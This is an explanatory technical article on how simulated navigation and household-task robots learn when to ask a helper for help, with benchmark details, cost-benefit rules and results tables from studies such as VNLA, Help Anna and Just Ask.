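# How navigating and instruction-following robots learn when to ask for help

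## The tasks, the agents and the decision to ask

An embodied agent is a program that perceives and acts through a robot body, either physical or simulated. Researchers train such agents to follow directions through a building, find objects and do household chores. Some of these agents can also ask for help from a helper, which may be a person or another program. At every step, they must also decide whether to ask or continue alone.

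*Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a run in which an agent asks for help twice. The agent is in a bathroom, in a building that was not in its training data, and is told to find a towel in the kitchen. Two towels are in front of it. They are the wrong ones, but the agent has only a first-person camera image and the words of the request to go on, with no map, position or room label. It could stop there and fail, keep searching, or ask for help. It passes the towels, leaves the bathroom, enters an unfamiliar part of the building and asks. The helper replies with a subgoal, a shorter and easier task on the way to the main one: "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left". This brings the agent nearer to the kitchen. It asks again, and the second subgoal brings the right towel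 into view. The agent has now used all the requests it is allowed, so it covers the last stretch without help.

The researchers picked that run as an illustration, so the averages matter more. Their agent met the task's success condition in 34.5% of episodes in unseen environments (buildings absent from the training data) and 52.1% in seen ones. An agent that could not ask for help did so in 6.4% and 28.4%, respectively. The helper was always a scripted oracle, a program that answers using the full map, the agent's position and the target's location.

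### What the agents have to do

Some requests describe the route. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) collected 21,567 route instructions, averaging 29 words, for the Room-to-Room benchmark. In one, the agent must go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway to some moose antlers on a wall. The agent succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 m from the goal, whatever path it took. Anderson and colleagues point out that people also use gestures and dialogue to clear up ambiguous directions, but the benchmark offers neither, so the agent cannot ask anything.

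Object navigation (ObjectNav) gives the agent no route, only a category of object to find, such as a chair, and any chair counts. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) sets out a working group's agreed criteria for success. The agent must issue a stop action at a spot where its body fits, within about 1 m of the object's surface, and the object must be visible. Details like these affect the scores. Under a lenient reading of "visible", the object qualifies if the agent could see it by turning its camera on the spot, but the challenges described in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) required the object to be in the frame already. The towel task is a variant of object navigation that also specifies the room, since any towel in the kitchen counts.

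In instance navigation, the agent must find one particular object among similar ones. In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), the opening request can be as short as "Find the picture", in a building that holds five other pictures on average. The agent can move forward 0.25 m, turn 15°, stop or ask a person, who is assumed to know the target fully and answer truthfully. How much there is to ask depends on the opening request. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions at six levels of detail, from "bed" to a blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand. The word "bed" would be a complete request in object navigation, but in instance navigation it leaves out nearly all the detail that identifies the target.

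Household instruction following also requires agents to handle objects. The standard benchmark, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), has 25,743 written directives for 8,055 demonstrations of about 50 steps each. It covers seven types of task, such as rinsing a mug and putting it in the coffee maker, or heating a potato and leaving it on the counter. Some changes to objects can't be undone. If an agent is told to clean an apple and put it in the refrigerator, but slices the only apple in the room, it can no longer complete the task. A wrong guess can therefore be much worse than a detour, which strengthens the case for asking first. ALFRED is still in use; *AgentSpec* (2026) tests agents on seven of its tasks, one per type, with a limit of 200 steps.

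### The simulated buildings

Nearly all of this happens in simulators, and the names Matterport3D, Habitat and AI2-THOR recur. Matterport3D is a set of scans of 90 real buildings, with 10,800 panoramic views. Anderson and colleagues turned it into a simulator in which the agent jumps between viewpoints, on average 2.25 m apart, along a graph of permitted moves that they checked by hand. The agent cannot walk into a wall, and every action has exactly its intended effect. Habitat is a more general platform that loads 3D scans, including Matterport3D's, and lets the agent move in small steps over the open floor. AI2-THOR has rooms that 3D artists designed, and it adds objects that an agent can pick up, open, switch on or slice.

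All three give the experimenter a complete record of where everything is, which no real house does. A path-planning program can use the record to work out the best next move from any position, so the experimenter can generate correct answers to an agent's requests automatically. But the evidence base is narrow. According to the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2022), four datasets in which agents request help in language, VNLA (the towel task), HANNA, Just Ask and CVDN, all use Matterport3D. Much of the early evidence on asking therefore comes from the same 90 buildings. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that most of these are very tidy, often luxurious and almost empty of people.

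### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed so far. In most of these systems, it is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Nguyen and colleagues use two policies: a navigation policy, which chooses movements, and a help-request policy, which decides at each step whether to ask. Taioli and colleagues instead include "Ask" as an action alongside the movements.

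An episode is one attempt at a task. It begins with a building, a starting position and a request, and it ends when the agent stops or runs out of steps. A reward is a number the agent receives during the episode, for instance 1 on success and 0 otherwise.

In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions of a teacher, a program available only in training. For navigation, the teacher is usually a shortest-path algorithm that has the full map. Anderson and colleagues trained one agent by letting the teacher's action move it at each step, and another by letting it choose its own moves while the teacher supplied the correct action as a label. The first agent never left the ideal path during training, so it got no practice in recovering from its mistakes. It succeeded 27.1% of the time in buildings seen in training, against 38.6% for the second agent. In unseen buildings the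 gap was smaller, at 19.6% against 21.8%.

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The agent tries actions, and training makes those that led to more reward more likely. This usually takes many more attempts than imitation learning, which Microsoft's *HELP! Training assistive indoor agents to ask for assistance via imitation learning*, a plain-language account of the towel project, gives as one reason for choosing imitation. The article also explains why designers have to limit requests for help. Answers raise the success rate, so an agent that gains from success and loses nothing by asking will learn to ask at every step. Designers either set a help budget (a fixed limit on requests per episode) or subtract a penalty from the reward for each request.

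### When a request is worth making

The basic rule is short: ask when the expected gain in task value from the answer exceeds the cost of the request. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, and if $p_0$ is the agent's chance of success alone, $p_1$ its chance after an answer and $c$ the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

$$p_1 - p_0 > c.$$

Suppose the agent that has just left the bathroom has a 0.4 chance of finding the kitchen towel alone and a 0.7 chance after an answer. Finding the towel scores 1, and each request subtracts 0.1. The agent should ask, because its expected score is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it asks and 0.4 if it keeps searching alone. If its chance alone were 0.65, an answer would add only 0.05, less than the penalty for asking, so it should keep searching.

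The 0.7 is already an average over the possible answers. If a helper gives a useful answer three times in four, raising the chance of success to 0.8, and otherwise gives a useless one, leaving it at 0.4, the average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The penalty for asking has to be in the same units as success, so a penalty of 0.1 means that ten questions are as bad as one failed task. Setting it requires a judgment about someone's patience, which a simulator can't provide. In a long episode, both chances should also account for what the agent can still do later, including asking, because one more step might bring the kitchen into view without a question.

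The idea is much older than these agents. Decision theorists call the gain the value of information, and *Value of Assistance for Mobile Agents* (2023) adapts it to help for robots that are unsure of their own position. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies it to a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1 unit. A wrong diagnosis costs 11 in total, because the robot must undo the wrong repair and then do the right one. A question costs 3, and the answer is correct 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, its expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 59%. If a question costs 6, the break-even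 point falls to 24%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

### Why the agent cannot simply look the numbers up

The agent does not have the numbers that calculation needs. Its chance of succeeding without help depends on how well it navigates and on where the target is, which it is still trying to find out. Its chance after an answer depends on what the helper will say and whether the agent can use it. Finding the best moments to ask is hard even for a program with perfect information. Nguyen and colleagues note that these moments depend on the internal state of the agent's network and on a navigation policy that keeps changing during training. Finding them exactly therefore takes a lot of computation, so they used rules of thumb instead. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask When It Pays*, face the same difficulty in instance navigation. They want to calculate how much each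 answer narrows down the target, but nobody can observe the required probabilities in a real scene, so they estimate the typical value of each kind of question from collections of human-written navigation language.

Another stand-in for the gain from asking is the agent's own uncertainty. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measures how evenly its probabilities are spread over a person's possible goals and compares the result with a penalty for interrupting. The penalty is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. This is sensible, but an agent can be very uncertain and still gain nothing from an answer, as when it cannot tell which of two identical mugs to fetch and either would do.

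Pathak and Krishna asked six openly available vision-language models (language models that also take images) how sure they were, and the answers were of little use. When diagnosing dropped objects from camera images, one model put its confidence at 50 out of 100 in every episode, and another put it at 100 even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. The models also did not match how often they asked for help to the penalty for asking. One asked in every episode whether the penalty was 1 or 10, while another asked in only 19–29% of episodes and lost most where the penalty was lowest. These were fairly small models, of 7 to 16 billion parameters, tested on about 35 episodes for each type of failure, and the study did not include the leading commercial systems. At least for models of this kind, developers have to measure $p_0$ from past performance or train the agent to estimate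 it.

### Three ways of being stuck

How far an answer raises the chance of success depends on why the agent is stuck.

The instruction may be ambiguous. In an example from Microsoft, a household robot sent to check whether the back door is open first has to ask which door its owner means. Exploring the house would not settle this, because only the owner knows. "Find the picture" is ambiguous in the same way when there are six pictures. Before it can ask, an agent has to notice the ambiguity. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested agents that answer questions about their surroundings and found that they failed to recognise ambiguous or underspecified queries. Larger models, different prompts and further training brought only superficial gains.

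The agent may instead lack knowledge of the building. The towel request was clear, but the agent did not know where the kitchen was. Both problems can occur in one episode. In an example from *SAIN* (2026), a navigation system for mobile robots, the robot first asks what the washing machine looks like and learns that it is a white-grey front-loader in the storage room. It then asks for directions at step 14 and again at step 198, when it is in a hallway.

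These two can be hard to tell apart. *Ask to Evolve* (2026) shows an agent told to stop at the doorway before a bedroom. At the end of a hallway it finds a wooden door on the left and an archway ahead, asks which one is meant, and goes through the archway. An agent that already knew where the bedroom was might not have found the instruction ambiguous. A rough test is to imagine giving the agent a complete map. If the map would answer its question, the agent lacked knowledge of the building, but if two candidates would remain, the instruction was ambiguous.

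An agent can lack the skill to complete a task even when it has a map and a perfectly clear instruction. In another episode from *Ask to Evolve*, the agent has to find a bookcase with diamond-shaped compartments. After asking a question, it identifies the right bookcase, but the episode fails because it stops 0.73 m from the reference target when the task allows 0.25 m. Asking again which bookcase was meant would not change the chance of success, so by the rule above another request would be a waste, however little trouble it caused.

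Lack of skill accounts for a large share of failures in the older benchmarks. On Room-to-Room's test buildings, the best agent that Anderson and colleagues trained reached the goal 20.4% of the time. People given the same written directions reached it 86.4% of the time, so the directions were evidently good enough. The first agent that Shridhar and colleagues tried on ALFRED completed fewer than 5% of the tasks, even though it had step-by-step instructions as well as the goal. More instructions would not have helped either agent much. Current agents are far more capable.

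A helper can make up for some of the skills an agent lacks by telling it which movements to make, as in the towel run. The agent must still learn to turn instructions like "go forward, turn left" into the right actions.

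## Learning to ask by imitating a teacher that knows the map

The agent in the towel run had to learn when to ask and how to turn the reply into movements. Nguyen and colleagues taught it both skills by imitation. One teacher supplied the correct movement at each step, and another supplied the correct decision about whether to ask. Both teachers had the same complete information as the helper, but only the helper stayed with the agent after training.

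The agent trained on 94,798 tasks in 61 buildings. Each task was a request such as "Find a cup in one of the bathrooms". The agent had at most 25 steps per episode and succeeded if it stopped within 2 m of a suitable object.

### From image to movement

At each step, the agent receives a new camera image, and its navigation policy gives a probability to each of six actions: turning left or right by 30°, tilting the camera up or down, going forward and stopping. Before the agent acts, these tentative probabilities go to the help-request policy, along with the image, the number of requests left and the internal state of the navigation network. The agent has little reason to ask for help if going forward has a probability of 0.95, but a hint could be useful if turning left and turning right have 0.4 each.

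The help-request policy then chooses between asking and carrying on. A request is only a signal, with no worded question. The helper always replies by working out the next four actions on the shortest path to the target and putting them into words with a fixed template. It merges repeated actions, so "turn 60 degrees right" in the towel run stood for two of the four actions, each a 30° turn.

The agent puts these words in front of the original request, so its goal now begins with a turn to the right and ends with a towel in the kitchen. The navigation policy then runs again on the same image, with the longer goal and a record that the agent has just asked for help. The agent acts on this second set of probabilities. The subgoal stays at the front of the goal until another request for help replaces it, so the agent has to keep track of how much of the subgoal it has already done.

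### Why the teacher moves the agent after a request

On Room-to-Room, agents had learned better when they chose their own movements and the teacher only labelled the correct ones. Subgoals cause a problem for this approach. Suppose the subgoal is "turn left, go forward" and the agent turns right. Going forward would now take it the wrong way. The teacher recalculates the shortest path from the new position and labels a left turn as correct, then another, while the goal still contains the old directions. After enough examples like this, the agent may learn to ignore the helper's words because they don't reliably match the labels.

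Nguyen and colleagues avoided this by letting the teacher move the agent for the four steps after each request. This keeps the agent on the route that the helper described, so the helper's words always match the labels. At all other times during training, the agent moves itself. After training, it has to follow the subgoals without the teacher.

Nguyen and colleagues called this setting imitation learning with indirect intervention. The intervention is indirect because the helper only adds information to what the agent reads, as a passenger gives a driver directions. In their tests, this worked about as well as having the helper take the controls. However, the agent gets no practice in recovering from a subgoal it has misread, a limitation they acknowledged and left for later work.

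During training, the teacher makes every decision about asking for help, and the help-request policy only learns to predict those decisions.

### The five rules of the help-request teacher

The teacher followed simple rules of thumb. As long as the agent had requests left, the teacher would have it ask if any of these held:

1. The agent was more than 8 m from the nearest point on the shortest path.
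2. Its tentative probabilities were close to even.
3. It had been at the same viewpoint for the last nine steps.
4. It had at least as many requests left as steps.
5. It was at the goal, but its most probable action was to go forward.

The second rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probabilities are spread. Entropy is highest when all six actions are equally likely, at about 1.79 with natural logarithms. The rule applies when the agent's entropy is within 1.0 of that maximum, so above about 0.79. This threshold is low enough that an agent can count as confused even when it clearly favors one action. If it gives going forward a probability of 0.70 and each other action 0.06, its entropy is about 1.09 and the rule applies. If those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.03, its entropy is about 0.66 and it doesn't count as confused.

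An agent can check rules 2, 3 and 4 itself, because they depend only on its own probabilities, its own movements and two counters. Rules 1 and 5 require the map, which the agent doesn't have, so it must learn to guess from what it sees when they would apply. Nguyen and colleagues saw this as an advantage of the method, since a designer can build any knowledge into the teacher, including knowledge the agent will never have.

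### How much the timing of requests mattered

Nguyen and colleagues compared five strategies for deciding when to ask, and each agent used the same strategy in training and testing. The four agents that could ask had the same help budget, which came to two or three requests in the longest episodes.

| When the agent asked | Success in seen environments (%) | Success in unseen environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
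| Never | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| At every step from the start, until the budget ran out | 40.3 | 20.0 |
| At random steps | 43.0 | 25.1 |
| When the learned policy chose | 52.1 | 34.5 |
| When the teacher chose | 52.3 | 35.0 |

In unseen environments, help at random moments raised the success rate by almost 19 percentage points, and better timing added about 9 more. Roughly two-thirds of the gain therefore came from having help, whatever its timing.

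Asking at every step from the start was the least effective way to use the budget. One likely reason is that the replies overlap. Replies to three requests made one movement apart describe only six different actions, whereas replies to three well-spaced requests describe twelve. But asking early is not in itself a mistake. The learned policy made more than half of its requests in the first fifth of the episode. In seen environments, the agent that used its budget at the start ended up in the right type of room more often than the one that asked at random (59.6% against 54.6%). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that once this agent had taken the first few steps towards a room it knew, it could find the rest of the way from memory.

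The learned policy did almost as well as its teacher, so the rules were easy to imitate. By changing the thresholds in those rules, the researchers could produce a teacher that led to more successes but was harder for the agent to copy.

A room contains only a few viewpoints, so the agent might have been finding the right room and stopping near the object by luck. To check, the researchers gave it requests that named no room, such as "Find a cup". It had evidently learned to recognise objects, because it still succeeded in 41.6% of episodes in unseen environments. An agent that had trained on such requests but asked for help at random succeeded in 33.4%.

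### What the learned policy added to an uncertainty test

The most informative result is in the study's appendix, where Nguyen and colleagues trained agents with only some of the teacher's rules.

| Rules in use | Success in seen environments (%) | Success in unseen environments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (never asks) | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| The two map rules, with a 2 m limit | 30.4 | 8.5 |
| The two map rules, with a 4 m limit | 39.5 | 8.8 |
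| The two map rules, with an 8 m limit | 30.7 | 5.6 |
| The three rules that need no map | 51.9 | 35.5 |
| All five rules, with an 8 m limit | 52.1 | 34.5 |

Without the map rules, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of episodes in unseen environments, one percentage point more than with all five rules. The map rules therefore brought no visible benefit, but the difference is too small to show that they did harm. The researchers ran each evaluation with five random seeds, which doesn't measure how much the result would vary if they trained the agent again.

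This weakens the case for learning when to ask, at least in this task. Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out that an agent can apply the three remaining rules directly, without a help-request network or a teacher. The learned policy therefore seems to add little or nothing to a simple test in which the agent asks if the probabilities are nearly even, if it hasn't moved for nine steps, or if it would otherwise finish with unused requests.

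The uncertainty rule probably triggered most of the requests. The ablation kept the three rules together, so it can't confirm this, but the timing of the requests is a strong clue. More than half came in the first fifth of an episode, which is five steps at most. The other two rules don't apply that early, because the agent can't yet have stood still for nine steps and still has far more steps left than requests.

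The map rules worked badly in new buildings partly because nothing in a camera image shows how far the agent is from a path it has never seen. In a familiar building, the agent can recognise that it has wandered into the wrong wing. With a 4 m limit, the map rules raised success by 11 points in seen environments but by only 2 in unseen ones, as one would expect if the agent had memorised places. Nguyen and colleagues thought 61 buildings were too few for the agent to learn anything more general. They expected the rules to do better in Gibson, a larger collection of scanned buildings, but it had few object labels at the time.

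Their other explanation is that the agent had memorised its training tasks by near the end of training. It rarely strayed from the path or walked past the goal, so the teacher rarely had reason to make it ask. The agent therefore learned a bias against asking before it moved to buildings where it would often be lost. This also fits the poor result with the 8 m limit, since an agent that knows the building would hardly ever exceed it.

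### Helpers who know only some routes

In the towel task, the helper was always present, knew everything and spoke in templates. *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) replaced it with simulated helpers who stand at fixed places in the building and know only certain routes from there. The agent can ask only within 2 m of the start of a route. It has no help budget, so the main limit on asking is that it has to come across a helper first.

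In one example, an agent in a bedroom has to find a mug and gets lost near a bathroom, where it asks a helper for directions. The helper gives it a written instruction for reaching a coffee table in the living room, along with an image of the view there. The agent follows the instruction until what it sees matches the image, then resumes looking for the mug. When it gets lost again, it asks for help and is directed to the kitchen.

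The helper chooses whichever of its routes passes closest to a mug and picks the point where the agent should leave that route. When the agent leaves, it also receives an image of the view at the goal nearest to that point. These helpers know less than the one in the towel task, but a single request still gives the agent a lot of information.

The instructions came from Room-to-Room, where people had written them in ordinary English. Each building had an average of 211 routes connecting 125 locations. Covering every ordered pair of 125 locations would take 15,500 instructions, but Nguyen and Daumé proved that far fewer are enough. Suppose the locations are arranged as a tree, and each has instructions to and from the locations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on levels above it. An agent can then travel between any two locations by following a few instructions in sequence. For $N$ locations this takes at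 most $2N\log_2 N$ instructions, or about 1,740 here. The proof assumes that the agent follows every instruction perfectly. The actual routes were selected at random, not built from such a tree.

Nguyen and Daumé didn't need the teacher to move the agent after a request. Each subtask ends at the place shown in the image, so the teacher can label the shortest path there even after the agent takes a wrong turn. The agent used its own policies throughout training and could learn from its mistakes.

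### A loss against repeating mistakes

Lost agents tend to go in circles. To discourage this, Nguyen and Daumé changed the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In ordinary imitation learning, the loss for one step is $-\log \pi(a^*)$, where $\pi(a^*)$ is the probability that the agent gives to the teacher's action. It falls as the agent becomes more likely to do what the teacher would do. They added a second term:

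$$L = -\log \pi(a^*) + \frac{\alpha}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\log \pi(a).$$

Here $A$ is the set of wrong actions the agent has already taken at this location while following the same instruction, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the new term, which was 1 in the final agent. If $A$ is empty, the term disappears.

Suppose the agent is back in a hallway where it earlier went into a bathroom by mistake. It gives the correct door a probability of 0.3 and the bathroom 0.6, so the loss is 1.20 − 0.51 = 0.69. If it lowers the bathroom to 0.1 and moves the remaining 0.5 to other doors it hasn't tried, the loss falls to 1.20 − 2.30 = −1.10, even though the correct door stays at 0.3. Training therefore favours trying a new door over repeating a known mistake.

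For this to work, the agent must recognise when it has been in the same situation before. Nguyen and Daumé gave it a memory that looks up nearly identical earlier situations and subtracts part of their record from that of the current situation, so the network can distinguish a second visit from the first.

In unseen environments, the new loss raised the success rate from 41.9% to 45.4%, and the share of steps on which the agent repeated an earlier navigation mistake fell from 25.2% to 20.5%. The loss had a much larger effect on asking, cutting repeat requests from the same place during the same subtask from 39.9% of all requests to 10.8%. On a separate set of seven unseen validation buildings, removing the memory lowered the success rate from 45.4% to 38.7% and raised the number of requests per task from 4.5 to 8.5.

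### Predicting whether the agent will make progress

The help-request teacher in *Help, Anna!* uses a more ambitious rule than any in the towel study. It has the agent ask for help in two cases, provided the agent hasn't already asked at that location. The first is when the agent is lost, meaning that it will never get closer to its current target than it is now. The second is when the agent's top choice of movement is wrong and its probabilities are too spread out. An even split between three actions is spread out enough to qualify, but one between two is not.

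The teacher labels all the steps after the episode ends, because nobody can tell partway through whether the agent will get closer to the target later. Suppose the agent is 12 m from the target at step 7. If it later comes within 5 m, it wasn't lost at step 7. If 12 m is the closest it ever gets, the teacher marks step 7 as a moment to ask.

This is closer to the cost-benefit rule than to a test of uncertainty, because the teacher looks at what happens if the agent carries on alone. But it covers only half of that rule, since the teacher never checks whether an answer would help. Nguyen and Daumé proved that the teacher recommends an action that brings the agent closer to the target whenever such an action exists. In their proof, if neither asking nor carrying on would lead to progress, it doesn't matter which the teacher recommends, but only because this task doesn't penalize requests. If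 it did, asking in such a case would incur a penalty with no benefit.

At each step, the agent also had to predict which of the teacher's conditions held: whether it was lost, whether it was both uncertain and wrong, and whether it was new to this location. In the unseen validation buildings, this extra training cut requests from 8.1 per task to 4.5 but barely changed the success rate (45.4% with it, 45.7% without). In seen buildings, it raised the success rate from 69.5% to 86.1%.

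Nguyen and Daumé think the lack of improvement in new buildings has the same cause as the trouble with the map rules. The better an agent navigates in its training buildings, the fewer examples it gets of needing help. The agent without the extra training navigated those buildings worse, so it had more such examples to learn from. They left the problem unsolved, and their final agent was cautious about asking. When it predicted that it was lost in a new building, it was right 76.9% of the time, but it recognised fewer than half of the times it was lost.

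### Results of *Help, Anna!*

The published success rates were 47.5% in unseen environments and 88.4% in seen ones. Nguyen and Daumé later asked other researchers to use 45.4% and 86.7% instead. In the original evaluation, agents ran in batches, and resetting one agent's short-term memory also reset the others'. This sometimes freed an agent from a loop and made the results depend on which tasks shared a batch. The corrected figures come from running one task at a time.

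| When the agent asked | Seen: success (%) | Seen: requests per task | Unseen: success (%) | Unseen: requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 17.2 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| At random, with a probability of 0.2 | 78.4 | 4.1 | 36.0 | 6.6 |
| After walking for at least five steps | 86.6 | 3.5 | 33.6 | 7.1 |
| When the learned policy chose | 86.7 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 4.4 |

In seen environments, asking every few steps worked as well as the learned policy but took more requests. In unseen environments, the learned policy beat random asking by more than 9 points with a third fewer requests. This is better evidence for learning when to ask than the towel study provides. However, *Help, Anna!* does not compare the policy with a plain uncertainty test, which was the strong competitor in the towel study. Training also collapsed for the agents with fixed or random asking rules when the loss against repeated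 mistakes had its full weight, so Nguyen and Daumé halved that weight for them, which may account for some of the gap.

In new buildings, the agent's main weakness was that it often failed to carry out the help it had asked for, rather than that it asked at the wrong moments. When the teacher took over the navigation during subtasks, in effect following every instruction perfectly, success rose from 45.4% to 79.0%. The same change added less than 4 points in buildings the agent had seen during training. The agent had fewer than 9,000 instructions to learn from. The wording of the instructions still helped it somewhat, since its success rate in new buildings was 29.9% when it had only the target image.

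### Imitation of asking teachers in 2025 and 2026

Both systems are dated, so their success rates don't show what a current agent can do. The agent in *Help, Anna!* had about 15 million parameters, and each study trained its agent in under a day on a single graphics card.

Researchers still use the method, with large pretrained models in place of small networks. In *GG-Nav*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters for instance navigation. A program explored simulated buildings and produced 40,000 example routes. Whenever a new object of the right category came into view, the program inserted a question about it, and a scripted oracle answered. The model learned to reproduce these examples. On VL-LN, a benchmark for instance navigation with questions, it succeeded in 42.0% of episodes and asked 3.01 questions per episode. The next best system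 succeeded in 25.4% and asked 1.98.

This rule avoids the weakness of the map rules because it depends on something the agent can see. But it ignores the agent's uncertainty and the downside of asking. Most of the improvement also didn't come from asking. Zhu and colleagues trained a version that saw only selected camera frames and went straight to an action, and it succeeded 20.8% of the time. Adding the frames between decisions raised this to 36.8%, with the rule for asking unchanged.

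People can serve as the teacher too. For *DialNav* (2025), human annotators completed navigation tasks in pairs. One navigated and decided when to ask for help, and the other acted as a remote guide. This is slow and expensive, and the dataset has only about 2,000 episodes. *Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation* (2026) adds 238,000 synthetic ones. In a tenth of the synthetic routes, the navigator mistakes its position, takes a wrong turn or explores. These routes should help with the old problem that agents see too few examples of being lost.

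As one alternative to imitation, *Ask to Evolve* gives the agent an action for asking a person and lets it decide when and what to ask, based on its goal, its observations and relevant experience.

In its most direct test, imitation did much worse than reinforcement learning. Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, used each method to train the same small multimodal model to fetch a particular object after an ambiguous request. For imitation, they wrote an expert program that searched the whole scene, got a series of questions from a language model that knew the target, and then fetched the object. The model succeeded in 48.2% of episodes in unseen environments after training on about 40,000 of these demonstrations, and in 89.8% when trained with reinforcement learning instead.

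The imitator asked fewer questions, 1.5 times the minimum number needed, compared with 2.6 times for the other agent. On tasks with unfamiliar forms of ambiguity, it asked only 0.8 times the minimum, too few to identify the object reliably, and its success rate dropped to 34.1%, compared with 65.2% for the other agent. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that asking too few questions may explain the difference in success. The demonstrations may also have contributed, since they included only successful runs and never showed the expert recovering from a mistake.

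## Learning to ask by trial, reward and a price per request

An agent that learns to ask by reinforcement learning has no teacher to tell it when to ask. "Ask" is one of its actions, alongside "turn left" and "go forward", and early in training it picks this action more or less at random. When it asks, it normally stays where it is, gets an answer and loses a small amount of reward, called the request price. Over many episodes, it has to learn which requests were worth the lost reward.

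The penalty for a request is usually small compared with the reward for success. *DialFRED* (2022), a benchmark for agents that ask questions during household tasks, rewards a completed task with 1 and subtracts 0.01 for each step, 0.05 for each question and 0.1 for an invalid question. *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and $-r$ for each request. An agent that learned perfectly from this reward would follow the basic rule $p_1 - p_0 > c$, with $r$ as $c$ and the effect of later requests included. The right value of $r$ isn't obvious in advance, so the method searches for one that keeps the total number of requests within a chosen limit.

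### How credit for a success reaches an earlier request

When the agent asks, all it receives at that moment is a loss. Any benefit comes later, perhaps when it finds the towel 20 steps on. What connects the two is the return, which adds up the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Suppose the reward for success is 1, the penalty for a request is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If the agent asks once and finds the towel 20 steps later, the return from the time of the request is −0.1 + 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.72. If it never finds the towel, the return is −0.1.

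The agent might have found the towel without asking, so a return of 0.72 doesn't show that the request helped. Many systems therefore train a critic, a network that predicts the agent's average return from its current situation. If the critic predicted 0.5, the return after asking was 0.22 higher than predicted, and training makes the agent slightly more likely to ask in similar situations. One episode can be misleading, but over thousands the agent should learn to ask mainly where asking works better than its other choices.

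In long episodes, discounting shrinks the reward for success. If the towel is 200 steps away, success is worth only 0.13, barely more than the penalty for a request. An agent that nearly always fails also has few successes to learn from. Singh, Weihs and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Ask4Help* when they trained an agent to ask for help with rearranging a room. The best agents then available failed about 93% of the time without help, and a penalty for failure was not enough to teach the agent when to ask, so the researchers had to switch to the rearrangement benchmark's own reward. Ramrakhya and colleagues likewise found that simple rewards were not enough for their fetching task, so they rewarded relevant questions step by step and did not penalize questions within a budget.

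Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. This speeds up learning, but it can also change what the agent learns to do, including how often it asks.

### A confidence threshold and a learned ask action

In *Just Ask*, Chi, Eric and colleagues (2019) compared a learned ask action with a very simple alternative. They used Room-to-Room, where written directions can be ambiguous. In one example, the directions mention a bed and the agent can't tell which bedroom to enter. The helper was a scripted oracle that replied with the next move on the shortest path to the target. An episode takes only about five moves, so one answer can give the agent about a fifth of the route.

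The simple agent had no training in asking. It asked whenever the gap between its two highest action probabilities fell below a threshold:

$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} < \varepsilon.$$

If the agent gives the left door a probability of 0.45 and the right door 0.40, the gap is 0.05, and it asks for help at every threshold Chi and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.5. If it gives them 0.65 and 0.25, the gap is 0.40, and it asks only at the highest threshold. Unlike entropy, this test ignores how the agent spreads the rest of its probability. A developer can add the rule to a finished navigation policy without further training.

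The other agent had an ask action and learned to use it while learning to navigate. It received a reward of 2 for stopping within 3 m of the target and a penalty of 2 for stopping anywhere else. Each request carried a penalty of between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the version. The agent was also trained with distance shaping, which rewards it for each metre it gets closer to the target, and deviation shaping, which penalizes it for straying from the route described in the directions. For example, if it takes a short cut through a kitchen that brings it 2 m closer to the target but leaves it 3 m off the route, it gains 2 and loses 3, for a net loss of 1.

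Without deviation shaping, the agent asked at every step. Chi and colleagues explain that an agent on the described route meets fewer ambiguous situations. The reward for getting closer to the goal probably contributed too, because the oracle's answers always lead along the shortest path, so the agent earns that reward immediately after almost every answer. With moves of about 2 m, the reward is much larger than a penalty of 0.1 per request.

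| Agent | Seen: success (%) | Seen: questions per episode | Unseen: success (%) | Unseen: questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 55.1 | 0 | 47.1 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 61.4 | 0.58 | 56.2 | 0.56 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 69.3 | 1.00 | 63.3 | 0.96 |
| Threshold 0.3 | 75.9 | 1.34 | 69.5 | 1.33 |
| Threshold 0.4 | 82.2 | 1.67 | 75.6 | 1.68 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 85.4 | 1.95 | 80.7 | 1.99 |
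| Learned, price 0.1 | 79.0 | 1.25 | 73.2 | 1.92 |
| Learned, price 0.2 | 69.0 | 0.84 | 71.0 | 1.59 |
| Learned, price 0.3 | 70.4 | 0.74 | 67.6 | 1.41 |
| Learned, price 0.4 | 63.2 | 0.38 | 59.8 | 0.85 |
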